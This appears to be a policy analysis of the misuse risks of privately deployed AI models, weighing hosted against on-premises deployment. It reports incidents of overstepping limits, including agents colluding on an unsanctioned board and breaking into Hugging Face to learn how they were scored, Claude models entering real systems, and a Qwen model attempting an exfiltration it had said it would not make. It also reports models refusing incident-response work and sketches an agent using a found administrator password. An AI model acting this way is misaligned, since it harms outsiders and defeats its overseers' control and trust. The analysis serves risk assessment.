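Most customers' controls are poor at spotting misuse that harms only outsiders, and AI shortens the time they have to spot it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy could easily start and finish overnight, so a security analyst who reviewed alerts each morning would see them only after the attack was over. To stop an attack that fast, the customer would need software that can suspend the model without waiting for a person, and would have to accept that the software will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

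Real attacks on well-defended networks should take longer than the simulation. A biological attack takes even longer, because the attacker has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and find a way to spread it. A weekly review of prompts might catch the attacker in time, if the customer keeps the prompts and the reviewer understands them.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The government tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of what agents may do beyond their instructions.

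In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

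These incidents support part of the first premise, because agents harmed outsiders whom nobody had asked them to attack. They also count against treating hosted deployment as safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the machines and employed AI safety specialists, yet failed to prevent the break-ins.

These break-ins are much weaker evidence about an ordinary company's agents. The testers had given the models hacking tasks, so breaking into a computer was close to what the testers had asked for. A bank's agent that checks loan files has no such task. The models were also among the most capable in the world, and none of the break-ins caused mass harm. They are a poor basis for estimating how often a Command A+ agent in an office might attack someone.

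The more relevant risk inside a company's network is probably an agent that uses access it wasn't given to get past an obstacle in legitimate work. Suppose an electricity company uses agents to update the software on its servers. One of them lacks a password, so it uses an administrator's password that it finds in an old file. If that password also gives access to the systems that control the grid, a careless update could cut off electricity to a city even though no one intended harm.

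Air-gapping would stop such an agent from reaching other organisations, which is an advantage of private deployment. It would not protect the company's own control systems if they were on the same network. The isolation also has to be real, and Anthropic's configuration error shows that even specialists can mistakenly believe a system is isolated.

Hosted deployment has a clearer advantage after an incident. OpenAI had records for METR to examine, and Anthropic could study how its own models had behaved. A private customer without logs could not reconstruct the agent's actions, and one with logs might never share them. In either case, the developer would have little chance of training the fault out of the next version.

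Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, which companies can run themselves, tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage service in Beijing from a closed test environment. Just before, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers who worry about where their data goes, and a single attempt doesn't establish why the model made it. Still, a company that monitored only the model's reasoning would have missed the attempted transfer. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped it whatever the model wrote, and a customer can do that without the developer's help.

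### When a better model is free

For deliberate misuse, the developer's loss of oversight matters only to the extent that the private model helps a wrongdoer more than the best alternative that nobody oversees. Let *p* be the wrongdoer's chance of success with the private model, and *q* the chance with that alternative.

added risk = *p* − *q*, or zero if *q* is higher

If a group would have a 4% chance of succeeding with the best open-weight model, a private model that gave it a 10% chance would add six percentage points. A private model that gave it only a 3% chance would add nothing, because the group would use the open-weight model instead.

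By this measure, a private contract for Large 4, Command A+ or Granite adds very little risk. Anyone can download the same weights, and a criminal who does so avoids identity checks, an employer's logs and a contract. Mistral and Cohere may have added risk by publishing their weights, but that is a separate matter from private deployment.

The leading Chinese models make the argument stronger for cyberattacks. Two of them beat Large 4 on the index that Mistral cites, and they can be very cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, GLM-5.2 an estimated $46 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $1.19, though it made less progress.

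Z.ai evidently thought its GLM-5.3 model could be dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The delay somewhat helps defenders who are repairing a particular flaw, but copies of the weights will remain in circulation for years after their release.

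The argument does not cover everything a private customer receives. A pharmaceutical company may have connected its model to unpublished research and laboratory equipment, and an employee could not reproduce that setup at home by downloading a model. AISLE's systems may be another exception if they perform better than the free alternatives. For those products, Cohere cannot assume that a wrongdoer already has something as good.

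It also takes today's open releases as given. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over whether those releases are wise. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that defences that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. If governments agreed with Papadatos and restricted new releases, *q* would fall behind as closed models improved, and the private copies would matter more. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far.

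### When nothing free is as good

The fourth premise is much easier to defend for frontier models, because no open-weight model matches the best closed ones. Frontier models are starting to run in customers' data centres. Amazon now installs Claude there through AWS AI Factories, and Google offers Gemini on machines with no outside connection.

Estimates of the gap differ somewhat. AISI found in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

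A private customer with a frontier model without safeguards would therefore have perhaps half a year's advantage over someone using the best downloadable model. Half a year can matter a great deal when abilities improve in jumps, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which always did. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If a customer removed the safeguards from a frontier model, the customer's victims would not have that time.

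The advantage would also be temporary. If the recent lag continued, an open model might match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so catching up could well take longer.

#### A strong model that refuses

Customers who run Claude or Gemini on their own premises get a copy with protected weights. If the protections work, customers cannot train the model to stop refusing requests. The relevant comparison is then between a stronger model that still refuses many requests and a weaker one that will comply with almost any request.

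Hugging Face's response to the July break-in suggests that a weaker model is sometimes more useful than a stronger one. Its staff first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to investigate and fight the attack, but the models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An attacker who needed similar help would often have been refused too, and could have made the same switch.

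That reduces the added risk of a protected frontier model without removing it. A patient attacker can still split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the espionage group did with Claude, and Anthropic could not see the pattern if the model ran in an AI Factory.

#### Customers with resources of their own

A government agency or a large company can also do more with a model than most criminals can, because it may have skilled hackers, laboratories, many chips and confidential data. The practical work of making a biological weapon may be a bigger obstacle than getting the information, and a state can do that work.

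Those resources also improve the alternatives. An agency with good engineers can fine-tune an open model for hacking, and a rich enough state can train its own. Suppose such a customer's resources triple every chance in the earlier example.

| Private model | Chance with it | Chance with the best free model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the free one | 9% | 12% | None |
| Frontier model | 30% | 12% | 18 percentage points |

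The numbers are invented, but they show why the customer's resources and the model's quality have to be considered together. A powerful customer gains nothing from an inferior private model, but with a superior one it gains three times as much as the group in the earlier example. It also controls the logs, the building and the staff who might object. The developer can do little about such a customer once the machines are running, so it would need to investigate the customer's identity and intentions before agreeing to the sale.
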